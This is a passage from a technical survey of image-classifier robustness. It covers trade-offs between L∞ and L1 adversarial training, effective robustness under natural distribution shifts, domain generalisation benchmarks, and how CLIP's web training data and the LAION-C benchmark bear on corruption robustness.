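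Better training methods might fix poor transfer in some cases, but Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, proved that no method could succeed on one simple task. The label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. The input has one strong feature, $x_0$, which usually equals $y$, and $d$ weak features, each drawn from a normal distribution with mean $y\eta$ and variance 1. Because $\eta$ is small, a single weak feature barely helps to predict the label, but all $d$ together can predict it well. With $d=10{,}000$ and $\eta=0.02$, for example, their sum has the same sign as $y$ about 98% of the time.

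The proof compares two attacks.

1. The L∞ attacker may change every feature by up to $2\eta$, or 0.04 in the example. Shifting all the weak features by $-2y\eta$ gives them exactly the distribution that belongs to the opposite label. The strong feature stays as it was.
2. The L1 attacker has a total budget of 2. That is enough to reverse the sign of $x_0$, while the weak features stay as they were.
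3. Take an input with label $+1$ after the L∞ attack. Its strong feature is typical of $+1$ and its weak ones of $-1$. An input with label $-1$ after the L1 attack has the very same distribution, so no classifier can tell the two apart. Let $a$ be the probability that the classifier answers $+1$ on such inputs.
4. Let $b$ be the probability that it answers $+1$ on the reverse mixture, in which the strong feature is typical of $-1$ and the weak ones of $+1$.
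5. The accuracies under the two attacks are then

$$\text{Acc}_\infty=\tfrac12(1+a-b),\qquad \text{Acc}_1=\tfrac12(1+b-a),$$

and they add up to exactly 1.

The classifier has to rely on either the strong feature or the weak ones, and one attack corrupts only the strong feature while the other corrupts only the weak ones. Any gain in accuracy against one attack is therefore an equal loss against the other, and average accuracy across the two cannot exceed the 50% that guessing would achieve.

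Tramèr and Boneh do not claim that the conflict is inevitable for photographs, which are not made this way. In their CIFAR-10 experiments, the conflict was milder.

| Trained against | Accuracy under L∞ attack (%) | Accuracy under L1 attack (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| L∞ | 71.0 | 16.4 |
| L1 | 53.4 | 66.2 |
| The worse of the two for each image | 65.7 | 62.5 |

L1 training achieved 75% of L∞ training's gain against L∞ attacks, but L∞ training achieved only 25% of L1 training's gain against L1 attacks. One network could learn to resist both, but it lost 4 to 5 points on each. On MNIST's handwritten digits, the results were closer to the theorem. L1 training left accuracy under L∞ attack at 0%, and L∞ training left accuracy under L1 attack at about 12%, the same as for a network trained on clean images.

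On MNIST, one attack also made transfer from L∞ to L2 perturbations look stronger than it was. The L∞-trained network kept 78.1% accuracy under a gradient-based L2 attack, but only 14.0% under one that does not use gradients. The network had learned to ignore small pixel values, which left the first attack with no gradient to follow. Resistance to two types of perturbation separately does not guarantee resistance to a mixture. A CIFAR-10 network trained on L∞ changes and on rotations and shifts scored 65.7% when the attacker had to pick one type for each image, but 56.0% when the attacker could combine weaker versions of both.

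### A bound for unforeseen attacks

Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2022), in *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks*, asked when transfer can be guaranteed. They call an attack unforeseen if its set of allowed changes, $T$, contains the whole training set of changes, $S$, and more besides. Their bound depends on how far the network's features $h$ can move within such a set, which they call the variation:

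$$V(h,T)=\mathbb{E}_x\max_{x_1,x_2\in T(x)}\lVert h(x_1)-h(x_2)\rVert_2 .$$

The extra loss from facing an unknown attack $T$ instead of the training attack $S$ is at most a constant times $V(h,T)$, the variation in the model's features under $T$. Nobody can compute $V(h,T)$ for an unknown $T$, so Dai and colleagues assume an "expansion function" $s$ with $V(h,T)\le s(V(h,S))$, where $s(V(h,S))$ approaches zero as $V(h,S)$ does. Reducing the variation under the training attack then also lowers the bound for the unknown one.

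Dai and colleagues proved that such a function exists for certain linear features and L-p bounds. Measurements on 315 saved versions of ResNet-18 networks were consistent with such a function existing for L∞ and L2. It does not always exist. For example, if $S$ contains only the original image, the variation on $S$ is zero whatever the network does on other inputs. Dai and colleagues also warn that the bound can be too loose to predict the actual loss.

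Even so, the theory led to a useful method, which adds a penalty on variation to adversarial training. In L2 adversarial training on CIFAR-10, the penalty raised accuracy from 0.8% to 34.4% when the attacker could also warp the image, but only from 0.3% to 11.8% when the attacker could choose among all the perturbation types tested. Clean accuracy fell from 88.5% to 85.2%. Kaufmann and colleagues later tested the penalty on a 100-class version of ImageNet-UA, together with training that limits perturbations by their estimated visibility to people. The penalty raised UA2 from 26.2% to 29.5%.

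Another option is to choose a more realistic set of perturbations $S$. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) replaces the L-p bound with a model of natural variation, which describes how a particular nuisance factor changes images, and trains the classifier against the changes this model can produce. Researchers can learn the model from data when they have no formula for the variation, but they still need examples of it.

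## From synthetic corruptions to natural shifts

Corruptions and attacks are computer programs, so a researcher can apply them to any photograph and know exactly what changed. There is no such program for natural shifts like a new camera, a foreign street or a painter's style, so testing for them means collecting and labelling new pictures. Researchers therefore often use synthetic corruptions as a stand-in, assuming that a network that performs better under artificial noise and fog will also perform better under natural shifts. Two groups tested this assumption on ImageNet networks at about the same time and reached opposite conclusions.

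### Accuracy beyond what clean accuracy predicts

A network that is better at ordinary photographs is usually better at shifted ones too, so a higher score after a shift does not by itself show greater robustness. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, separate the two. Let $\mathrm{acc}_1(f)$ be a network's accuracy on the standard test set and $\mathrm{acc}_2(f)$ its accuracy on the shifted one. Its *effective robustness* is

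$$\rho(f)=\mathrm{acc}_2(f)-\beta\big(\mathrm{acc}_1(f)\big),$$

where $\beta(x)$ is the shifted accuracy to expect from an ordinary network whose standard accuracy is $x$. To find $\beta$, they took 78 networks trained on ImageNet alone with no special robustness method, converted each accuracy $p$ to log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, and fitted a straight line.

Suppose that, on the line for some shift, the odds of a correct answer are half the odds on the standard test set (all numbers here are invented). A network with 75% standard accuracy has odds of 3 to 1, which fall to 1.5 to 1 under the shift, so its expected accuracy is 60%. The table compares this network with three altered versions.

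| Network | Standard accuracy (%) | Shifted accuracy (%) | Expected (%) | Effective robustness | Change from original |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 75 | 60 | 60 | 0 | – |
| Version A | 80 | 67 | 66.7 | 0.3 | +7 |
| Version B | 60 | 50 | 42.9 | 7.1 | −10 |
| Version C | 75 | 66 | 60 | 6 | +6 |

Version A gains 7 points on the shifted test set, but almost entirely because it is a better classifier in general. Version B is far above the line but does worse than the original on both test sets. Taori and colleagues call the last column *relative robustness* and argue that a useful method has to raise both measures, as version C does.

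### 204 networks on unmodified photographs

Taori and colleagues tested 204 networks in 213 conditions. The natural shifts included ImageNetV2, a later test set collected using ImageNet's original procedure; ObjectNet, which shows objects from unusual angles and against varied backgrounds; and video frames. In a stricter video test, a network had to correctly classify the hardest of the neighbouring frames, which look nearly the same to a person.

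On ImageNetV2, standard accuracy predicted the ordinary networks' scores almost perfectly, and robustness methods hardly moved a network's score away from that prediction. The clearest case is a ResNet-50 trained on Gaussian noise, contrast, motion blur and JPEG compression. Its effective robustness, meaning its accuracy beyond what standard accuracy predicts, was 13.3 points on ImageNet-C, which includes those four corruptions, and 0.05 points on ImageNetV2.

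The next table shows how effective robustness on several corruptions correlated with effective robustness on the natural shifts, across the networks not used to fit the line.

| Corruption | ImageNetV2 | ObjectNet | Single video frames | Hardest neighbouring frame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all corruptions | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| Brightness | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.22 |
| Gaussian blur | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.26 |
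| Gaussian noise | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.71 |
| JPEG | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.44 | 0.80 |
| Fog | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.04 | −0.64 |

Average performance across corruptions predicts performance on ImageNetV2 poorly and on ObjectNet barely at all, but it predicts performance on video frames fairly well. Brightness has the highest correlation with ImageNetV2 in the table, yet a ResNet-50 trained on brightness changes had an effective robustness of −0.28 points on ImageNetV2. Training on brightness changes therefore does not give a network whatever makes some networks do well on both.

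The negative figure for fog probably comes from adversarially trained networks, which tend to do badly in fog. These networks averaged 6.7 points of effective robustness on the hardest frames of one video collection. But they resembled version B in the invented example, because the ResNet-50s among them were on average 8.5 points less accurate on those frames than the same network without adversarial training.

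Training on much more data was the main exception to these results, though it didn't help consistently. The best of the highly accurate networks gained about 2 points of effective robustness on ImageNetV2, while a ResNet-101 trained on 300 million images gained none.

ImageNetV2 may be a poor test of robustness, however. Networks lose 11 to 14 points of accuracy on it, but an analysis cited by Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues attributes most of this drop to statistical bias in how the new images were selected and estimates the corrected drop at 3.6 points. If that is right, robustness methods had little accuracy to recover. ObjectNet is a more demanding test, and corruption robustness was an even weaker predictor of performance there.

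### Paintings, blurred photographs and foreign storefronts

*The Many Faces of Robustness* (Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues, 2021) introduced new test sets for particular kinds of natural shift. ImageNet-R contains 30,000 paintings, cartoons, sculptures, embroideries, toys and other renditions of objects from 200 ImageNet classes. The people who assembled ImageNet had been told to collect only photographs, so such pictures should be rare in the training set. A second set contains 1,000 naturally blurred photographs from Flickr.

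For StreetView StoreFronts, the researchers trained networks to recognise 20 types of business in pictures taken in the United States, Mexico and Canada in 2019. They then tested the networks on pictures that differed in camera, year or country, changing one at a time. The table gives error rates for ResNet-50 networks, so lower is better. Its first column covers ordinary photographs of the same 200 classes as ImageNet-R.

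| Training | Photographs (%) | ImageNet-R (%) | Storefronts, as in training (%) | Older camera (%) | France (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.9 | 63.9 | 27.2 | 28.6 | 56.7 |
| Speckle noise | 8.1 | 62.1 | 28.5 | 29.5 | 57.4 |
| Stylised images | 8.9 | 58.5 | 29.9 | 31.3 | 59.3 |
| AugMix | 7.1 | 58.9 | 26.6 | 28.0 | 55.4 |
| DeepAugment | 7.5 | 57.8 | 30.5 | 31.2 | 59.1 |
| DeepAugment + AugMix | 8.0 | 53.2 | – | – | – |

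Combining DeepAugment and AugMix lowered the error on ImageNet-R by 10.7 points. The error on ordinary photographs was 0.1 points above the baseline, so better general accuracy cannot explain the gain. Every method that helped on ImageNet-C also helped on the naturally blurred photographs, where the same combination had the lowest error.

Nothing comparable happened with the storefronts. Images from the older camera added less than 2 points of error, so there was little to remove. Images from France doubled the error, and only AugMix reduced it, by 1.3 points. Hendrycks and colleagues point to the different architecture and shop design in France, which none of these augmentations imitates. They did not train a specialist model on French storefronts, so it is unclear how much of the extra error a better method could remove.

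A fourth test set varied the size, visibility, viewpoint and zoom of clothes in photographs. Ordinary training scored 77.6 on images like those in training and 55.1 on the changed ones (higher is better). AugMix raised both scores, to 80.4 and 57.3, but the gap between them grew from 22.5 to 23.1.

The results of Hendrycks and colleagues support using ImageNet-C as a guide to robustness to real blur and to changes of texture and style, but methods that do well on it barely helped on images of storefronts and clothes. These results are narrower than the paper's conclusion that ImageNet-C is a controlled and systematic proxy for real-world robustness.

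### Does similarity explain the conflict?

The two groups disagree more about how to summarise the facts than about the facts themselves. When Taori and colleagues added ImageNet-R and the DeepAugment networks to their own comparison, they found that a ResNet-50 trained with DeepAugment and AugMix had an effective robustness of 14.2 points on ImageNet-C and 10.2 on ImageNet-R, but none on ImageNetV2 or ObjectNet. Since the same method succeeds on some test sets and fails on others under the same measure, the choice of test set must explain much of the conflict.

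Mintun and colleagues propose as a reason that robustness should carry over from a synthetic transform to a natural shift if and only if the two are perceptually similar, and the two groups may have used pairs that differed in similarity. Mintun and colleagues are extending their finding about augmentations and corruptions to natural shifts, which they did not study.

The proposal fits the broad pattern. Artificial blur resembles real blur, and stylised training images use the styles of paintings, which are among the renditions in ImageNet-R, but a French shopfront looks like none of the corruptions. One small result is weak evidence against the proposal. *Random erasing*, which blanks out rectangles in the training images, imitates clothes hidden behind other things, and it raised the score on heavily hidden clothes from 41.2 to 42.6. But stylised images, which do not imitate this, raised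 it to 43.2. The evidence is weak because both methods also raised the score on ordinary test images, by 1.3 and 2.6 points respectively.

Such resemblances are easy to find after seeing the results. A proper test would measure the similarity first and then check whether it predicts the gains, but no such test appears to have been published. One obstacle is that Mintun and colleagues' distance compares an altered image with its original, and a photograph of a shop in Lyon is not an altered version of a North American one. Three other studies address closely related questions.

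Laugros and colleagues asked which sets of synthetic corruptions best predict how networks perform under natural shifts. They drew thousands of small test sets from their six categories of corruption and compared how much accuracy 21 networks lost on each set with how much they lost on five natural test sets. For sets of six corruptions, the average correlation with ImageNet-R was 0.64 when the corruptions came from two categories and 0.68 when they came from all six. The other four natural test sets showed the same trend.

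Sets of 18 corruptions, three per category, reached a correlation of 0.71 on ImageNet-R, compared with 0.57 for ImageNet-C. On ImageNetV2, however, ImageNet-C did better, with 0.86 against 0.79. That 0.86 may be so much higher than the 0.25 found by Taori and colleagues because Laugros and colleagues did not subtract what clean accuracy predicts. Their networks ranged from a small ResNet-18 to a large ResNeXt-101, and better networks may lose less accuracy under every shift. Variety in the corruptions seems to help prediction a little, but the experiment did not measure how similar any corruption was to a natural shift.

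The closest thing to a matched-pair test uses street scenes. In *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) tested networks that label every pixel of a picture as road, car, person and so on. The networks were all trained on clear daytime scenes. The researchers compared the networks' scores under medium-severity synthetic corruptions with their scores on real photographs taken at night or in fog, rain or snow.

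| Synthetic corruption | Real condition | Correlation across networks |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all 15 | All conditions | 0.76 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.87 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.68 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.35 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.27 |

Synthetic frost, which overlays a half-transparent picture of ice, predicted performance in real fog better than synthetic fog did, so a shared name clearly does not guarantee the best prediction. Synthetic brightness was unsurprisingly a weak predictor of performance at night, because it lightens a picture and night darkens it. Agnihotri and colleagues go too far in inferring from the overall correlation that researchers need not photograph bad weather, because fog and night, two of the four conditions, are poorly predicted by their nearest synthetic counterparts. The scores are also raw, so some of the 0.76 correlation may again reflect networks that are better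 at everything. The proposed explanation relies on similarity, which the researchers judged by name and eye and did not measure.

Baek, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution*, built a dataset that would allow the measurement. They showed 2,000 ImageNet pictures on a screen in a dark room and photographed each one repeatedly, with the lamps on or off and at different settings of camera sensitivity, shutter speed and aperture. This produced 202,000 images, each with a known original, so the distance between these real camera effects and any augmentation could be computed in the usual way.

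Baek and colleagues did not compute it, but they found that existing digital augmentations do not cover the shifts in their images. Adding real camera variations to those augmentations made a network more robust to both new camera settings and ImageNet-C. Photographs of a screen are only partly natural, because the scene never changes.

### Leaving one domain out

If synthetic corruptions are an uncertain guide, the obvious alternative is to train on several natural shifts and test on another. Researchers call this *domain generalisation*, where a domain is a source of data such as photographs, sketches or one hospital's scans. The usual test is *leave-one-domain-out*. With $D$ domains, the researcher trains a network $f_{-d}$ on all of them except $d$, tests it on $d$, and repeats this for each domain in turn:

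$$\frac1D\sum_{d=1}^{D}\mathrm{Acc}_d\big(f_{-d}\big).$$

PACS, a common dataset, has four domains (photographs, art, cartoons and sketches) and seven classes. Sabour and colleagues held out corruption types in the same way, but PACS has only four domains to average over, compared with their 15 corruption types.

By 2020, researchers had proposed dozens of training methods for this problem. Many are meant to make a network use only features that work in every training domain. CORAL, for example, adjusts the network so that the averages and covariances of its features match across domains. Ordinary training, known as *empirical risk minimisation* or ERM, just pools the data and minimises the average loss.

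*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) used the DomainBed framework to compare ERM with eight specialised methods on seven datasets. Every method got the same networks, the same augmentations and 20 random choices of settings. The researchers repeated the study three times, training 45,900 networks in all. ERM averaged 67.0% accuracy, and the specialised methods averaged between 65.5% and 67.2%, with CORAL the highest.

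ERM also beat the best previously published results on the four datasets where Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz made that comparison, for instance by 85.7% to 84.5% on PACS. They suspect that this is due to a larger network, strong augmentation and careful tuning, which they note might also improve the older methods. The result does not prove that no method can beat ERM.

How the settings were chosen mattered more than which method was used. ERM scored 67.0% when its settings were chosen on held-back images from the training domains, 63.8% when they were chosen by leaving out each training domain in turn, and 68.9% when they were chosen on the test domain itself, which is not allowed in practice. The drop to 63.8% is weaker evidence than it appears against Hanselle and colleagues' finding that it helps to choose a network on other kinds of corruption, because about four fifths of the drop comes from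 one artificial dataset of coloured digits, in which colour is linked to the label differently in each domain. On most of the other datasets, the first two procedures were within a point or so of each other.

The held-out domain is also less novel than it seems, because the networks for the larger datasets started from weights trained on ImageNet photographs. On PACS, ERM scored 97.8% when photographs were held out and 79.1% when sketches were. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz question whether anyone should expect a network to recognise cartoons it has never seen, when collecting a few labelled cartoons would be easier.

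Six years later, specialised methods have a modest lead in some comparisons. *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) reports PACS scores of 83.8% for ERM, 83.5% for CORAL, and 85.5% and 86.4% for the newer methods Fishr and SAGM. Its ERM score is almost 2 points below the one from 2020. The two scores are not strictly comparable because setups differ between papers, but the gap between these two versions of ordinary training is about as large as the newer methods' lead.

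An October 2026 paper, *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning*, shows how much the lead can depend on the setup. With the main network frozen and only the final part trained, its method gained 2 to 4 points on three DomainBed datasets. When the researchers trained the whole network, the method reached 95.0% and ERM 95.1%. But they ran this second comparison only with photographs held out, where hardly any method has room to improve. The paper doesn't show how the two would compare on sketches, where ERM with a frozen network scored 37.6%.

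Researchers have raised the same concern about models that combine several kinds of input, such as video and sound. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) attributes most of the gains reported before DomainBed to inconsistent testing, and sets up a common protocol for nine multimodal methods. The protocol also covers corrupted and missing inputs.

### Detectors trained on one shift and tested on another

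In *From Local Geometry to Global Pseudo-Labeling for Robust Positive-Unlabeled Learning*, Gabetni, Rocchi and colleagues (2026) directly compared synthetic corruptions with natural shifts as training data, but for detecting shifts rather than classifying objects. They trained detectors to tell whether an image comes from the original ImageNet distribution or a shifted one. A detector must keep the information that a robust classifier should ignore, so success at one task does not imply success at the other. For example, a detector may flag a slightly brightened photograph that every classifier gets right.

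The method uses images known to be ordinary and an unlabelled mixture of ordinary and shifted ones. It compares them in a vision transformer's feature space, and first marks the unlabelled images closest to the known ones as ordinary and the most distant as shifted. It then labels more images step by step, according to which group they are nearer to, and trains a small classifier on the labelled images.

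Gabetni and colleagues score detectors by *AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which equals the probability that a randomly chosen shifted image gets a higher "shifted" score than a randomly chosen ordinary one. Guessing gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%. If two shifted images score 0.9 and 0.4 and two ordinary ones score 0.5 and 0.1, the shifted image scores higher in three of the four pairs, so the AUROC is 75%.

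A detector was trained on each of four shifts and tested on the other three. GenImage consists of AI-generated pictures of ImageNet classes.

| Trained on (AUROC in %) | ImageNetV2 | ImageNet-R | GenImage | ImageNet-C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | – | 81.0 | 91.0 | 70.0 | 80.7 |
| ImageNet-R | 79.2 | – | 87.3 | 68.2 | 78.2 |
| GenImage | 89.7 | 81.7 | – | 72.6 | 81.3 |
| ImageNet-C | 62.8 | 71.2 | 56.8 | – | 63.6 |

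The detector trained on ImageNet-C transferred worst, with an average of 63.6% against 81.3% for the one trained on GenImage. It came last on every test set it shared with other detectors, and on generated pictures it was little better than guessing. The averages understate the gap, because those of the other three detectors include ImageNet-C, the hardest test set for each of them, while its own does not.

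At least one entry in these results is doubtful. For the detector trained on ImageNetV2 and tested on GenImage, Gabetni and colleagues report an AUROC of 91%, but they also report a false-alarm rate of 0.36% at a setting that catches 95% of the target images, which would put the AUROC above 94%. The 0.36 may have been meant as a fraction, which would make the rate 36%. The ranking would be the same either way.

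With features from a ResNet-50, the same method detected corruptions well when trained on them, reaching an AUROC of 99.3% on ImageNet-C. The detector may have learned the effects of particular corruptions, such as grain or blur, which paintings and generated pictures mostly lack. Training a separate detector on each of the 15 corruption types would show whether training on some of them transfers better than training on all of them together.

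## Web-scale training data and the search for corruptions it lacks

Every held-out test described so far depends on knowing what the training set contains. That is fairly easy with ImageNet's 1.3 million hand-checked photographs and a list of augmentations the researchers chose themselves. It is much harder with hundreds of millions or billions of lightly filtered pictures from the internet, which already include grainy night shots, shaky snapshots, snowstorms and badly compressed thumbnails. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) searched LAION-400M, a public collection of about 400 million captioned images, for the names of ImageNet-C's corruptions and related concepts. They easily found similar pictures for all four of ImageNet-C's corruption categories.

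CLIP, the best-known model of this kind, learned from 400 million web pictures and their captions. It learned to give each picture features similar to those of its own caption and unlike those of other captions. It classifies a photograph by choosing the class description whose features are most similar to the photograph's, so it needs no training on ImageNet.

OpenAI's original CLIP is less accurate than an ordinary ResNet-50 on ImageNet's own test photographs (63% against 76%), but more accurate on the paintings, toys and sculptures of ImageNet-R (69% against 36%). *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) traces this robustness mainly to the choice of training images, after ruling out the size of the training set, the use of captions and the form of the loss. This leaves open whether CLIP learned features that work on unfamiliar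 pictures or its training set simply included pictures like those in the test. *A Survey on the Robustness of Computer Vision Models against Common Corruptions* raises the same doubt about CLIP's scores on corrupted images.

### Presence is easier to prove than absence

One noisy photograph proves that a collection contains noise, but failing to find one proves little. Suppose a corruption makes up a share $q$ of the collection and someone inspects $n$ randomly chosen pictures. The probability of seeing no example is

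$$(1-q)^n\approx e^{-qn}.$$

If a corruption occurs once in a million pictures, a person who inspects 19,000 of them has a 98% chance of missing it, yet a collection of two billion would contain about 2,000 examples. Finding none among the 19,000 would show only, with 95% confidence, that the share is below about 3 in 19,000, which still allows more than 300,000 examples in the full collection. The missed examples could matter, because Mintun and colleagues found that a small share of noisy images in training was enough for a low error on noise.

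Companies keep many web-scale training sets private, including the one for the original CLIP, so outsiders often cannot inspect even a sample. Researchers have therefore tried removing images that resemble the test data from a public dataset and retraining on the rest, or designing corruptions that are unlikely to occur online.

### Removing the closest training images

Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, took the first approach. They measured the similarity of two pictures by the cosine of the angle between their CLIP features, which reflects both subject and style. One test set, ImageNet-Sketch, contains black-and-white drawings of ImageNet's classes. About 3.1% of these drawings had near-duplicates in LAION-400M, compared with 0.04% in ImageNet's training set. A CLIP model trained on LAION-400M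 recognised up to 69% of the drawings that had duplicates there, but 35% of those whose closest match had a similarity of 0.38.

That comparison doesn't establish the cause, because a drawing with many similar images online may also be easier to recognise. The researchers therefore changed the training set.

1. They removed duplicates and very similar pictures from LAION-400M, leaving about 200 million, and added ImageNet's training photographs.
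2. For each test image $t_i$, they found the most similar ImageNet training photograph and recorded the similarity,
$$s_i=\max_{x\in\text{ImageNet}}s(t_i,x).$$
3. They removed every LAION picture $x$ with $s(t_i,x)>s_i$.
4. They trained a new CLIP model from scratch on the remaining pictures.

For example, if the ImageNet photograph closest to a drawing of a dog had a similarity of 0.6, every web picture with a higher similarity to that drawing was removed. The remaining training set was therefore no closer to any test image than ImageNet was.

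| Pictures removed | Number (millions) | ImageNet photographs (%) | ImageNet-Sketch (%) | ImageNet-R (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 68.7 | 50.2 | 72.9 |
| Closest to ImageNet-Sketch | 8.3 | 68.3 | 44.8 | 69.4 |
| Closest to ImageNet-R | 5.7 | 68.7 | 46.9 | 69.5 |
| Closest to any of six test sets | 12.4 | 68.1 | 44.1 | 67.9 |

A network trained only on ImageNet that reached 68% on photographs would be expected to recognise about 14% of the drawings. CLIP's advantage before the pruning was thus about 36 points. Removing the closest pictures lowered its accuracy by 5.4 points, or 15% of that advantage, so near-copies of the test images were evidently not the main reason for its success.

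However, the pruning removed drawings of dogs that looked like the dogs in the test but left many other drawings, including drawings of other animals. Mayilvahanan and colleagues left open whether CLIP could combine what it learned from photographs of dogs and drawings of cats to recognise drawings of dogs. They did not try to remove all drawings, because they saw no clear rule for what counts as one. A tattoo might count, or a small sketch on an object in a photograph.

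### Training without drawings and paintings

Some of the same researchers attempted the full removal a year later (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024, *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*). They labelled 19,000 random LAION pictures as natural, rendition or ambiguous. Renditions have flat or simplified textures, as most drawings, paintings and graphics do. They then trained classifiers on these labels and set them to keep only clear cases, with a precision of 98%. This produced LAION-Natural, with 57 million pictures, and LAION-Rendition, with 16 million.

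The classifiers also showed that the 2023 pruning had left at least 11 million renditions in the most heavily pruned training set, almost as many as the total number of pictures it had removed.

The researchers then trained CLIP models on different sets of 57 million pictures. They also cleaned the test sets, because some of the supposed renditions were photographs and vice versa.

| Training set | Natural test images (%) | Rendition test images (%) |
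|---|---|---|
| LAION-Natural | 39.7 | 17.8 |
| 13 million pictures replaced by renditions | 39.0 | 40.8 |
| 16 million pictures replaced by renditions | 38.6 | 42.1 |
| Random LAION pictures | 37.0 | 39.6 |

CLIP trained without renditions was less than half as accurate on renditions as CLIP trained on random LAION pictures, although it was slightly more accurate on natural images. The ratio was around 0.4 on most rendition test sets and hardly changed between training sets of 4 million and 57 million pictures, so more photographs alone did not close the gap. Together, the two papers suggest that CLIP benefits greatly from training on drawings of some kind, even if they don't closely match the test drawings.

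The model did learn something about renditions from photographs. Its 17.8% accuracy is well above chance, and models trained on more photographs needed fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy. But part of the 17.8% may come from imperfect filtering. At 98% precision, one in fifty pictures in LAION-Natural, or more than a million, may not be a plain photograph.

The labelling rules are a more serious limitation for studying corruptions. Mayilvahanan and colleagues counted blurry, grainy and low-resolution photographs as natural if enough texture was still visible. LAION-Natural therefore contains images with flaws similar to the ImageNet-C corruptions, so the experiment tests transfer to a new style but not to a new corruption. The researchers expect other domains to behave similarly, but they did not test any. No one appears to have trained CLIP on a large web collection free of noise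 and blur. Removing compression would be even harder because so many web photographs are JPEG files.

In *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025) returned to the open question about cats and dogs, using much smaller training sets whose contents they controlled. They trained all their models mainly on photographs, and some also on clip art, infographics, paintings and very simple doodles. They then tested the models on sketches of selected classes.

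| Training images | Accuracy on the test sketches (%) |
|---|---|
| Photographs | 19.5 |
| Photographs and the other styles, no sketches | 30.1 |
| The same, plus sketches of other classes in the test's list of answers | 28.1 |
| The same, plus sketches only of classes outside that list | 36.9 |
| The other styles and sketches, including the tested classes | 44.3 |

Training on other styles closed 43% of the gap between the model trained on photographs and the one whose training data included sketches of the tested classes. But adding sketches of some other classes lowered accuracy by 2 points. Kempf and colleagues suspected that the model had learned to assign every sketch to one of the classes that had sketches in the training data. With their fourth training set, the sketched classes were no longer among the possible answers and accuracy rose, which supports this explanation.

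The other styles did not always help, and accuracy on doodles stayed low when they were the missing style, even with all the others in training. The researchers found that the model's internal features for doodles had little in common with those for other styles. A varied collection can therefore partly make up for a missing style, but how well depends on which style is missing.

### Mixing sources

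In *Quality Not Quantity*, Nguyen, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) trained CLIP models on six sources of 5 to 15 million captioned pictures each, including Flickr, Reddit, Wikipedia and the stock-photo site Shutterstock. No source gave the highest effective robustness (accuracy beyond what ImageNet accuracy predicts) on every test set. For example, Shutterstock was best on ImageNet-Sketch, and Reddit was best on ObjectNet, which shows objects from unusual viewpoints.

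The researchers then replaced half of a 15-million-image Flickr set with images from LAION. The resulting effective robustness was between that of Flickr alone and LAION alone. Using all 30 million images from both sources gave the same pattern, so the extra images did not lift the models above the smaller mixture's line.

Nguyen and colleagues proved a similar result for a simple classifier that separates two classes with a straight boundary. Let $a_1$ and $a_2$ measure how well training source $A$ points the classifier in the right direction for test sets 1 and 2, and let $b_1$ and $b_2$ do the same for source $B$. After a transformation of the accuracies, the slope of the line relating accuracy on test 2 to accuracy on test 1 is proportional to $a_2/a_1$ for source $A$ and $b_2/b_1$ for source $B$. If a share $w$ of the training examples comes from $A$, the ratio for the mixture is

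$$\frac{w a_2+(1-w)b_2}{w a_1+(1-w)b_1}.$$

If all the values are positive, the mixture's ratio always lies between the ratios of the two sources. In an invented example, source $A$ has a ratio of 1/4 and source $B$ has 3/4, so an equal mixture has a ratio of (1 + 3)/(4 + 4) = 1/2.

*Quality Not Quantity* concludes that mixing sources dilutes the robustness of the best one. This is true if the best source for the expected shift is known. If it isn't, the result can also be read in favour of mixing, because a mixture is more robust than the worst source. Dilution also doesn't have to lower accuracy much. In the 2024 experiment on renditions, replacing 13 million photographs with renditions lowered accuracy on natural images by less than a point and more than doubled it on renditions. *Quality Not Quantity* tests only natural shifts, so it is unclear whether mixing sources has the same effect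 on robustness to artificial noise or blur.

### Six distortions for web-trained models

Li and colleagues chose to invent new distortions, so artificial that even a web collection should rarely contain them. LAION-C, the resulting benchmark, has six:

- *Mosaic* replaces each tile of the picture with another photograph of similar average colour.
- *Glitched* displaces parts of the picture sideways and separates its colour channels.
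- *Vertical Lines* redraws the picture as short coloured strokes.
- *Geometric Shapes* covers it with 150 to 1,000 overlapping squares, circles, stars and other figures.
- *Stickers* pastes on 100 to 1,200 small patches cut from other photographs.
- *Luminance Checkerboard* changes the brightness of the picture in a checkerboard pattern.

Each distortion has five levels. The images come from ImageNet's validation set and belong to 16 everyday categories, so chance accuracy is again 6.25%. The researchers tested 58 vision models on the benchmark, and GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 48,000 of its 131,040 images.

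The LAION-C paper offers three pieces of evidence that LAION-C is less familiar to web-trained models than ImageNet-C is: the search by name, the finding that models perform worse on LAION-C, and the finding that its features are further from LAION's than ImageNet-C's are.

Many models did similarly well on a 16-category version of ImageNet-C, but their scores on LAION-C were often much lower and more varied. Some of this difficulty is deliberate, because the researchers chose distortions that challenged models in early tests and adjusted the strength until either people or a medium-sized vision transformer fell to chance at the highest level. ImageNet-C-bar avoided this problem by matching the difficulty of ImageNet-C, and most of the tested models that did not rely mainly on augmentation did no worse on it than on ImageNet-C.

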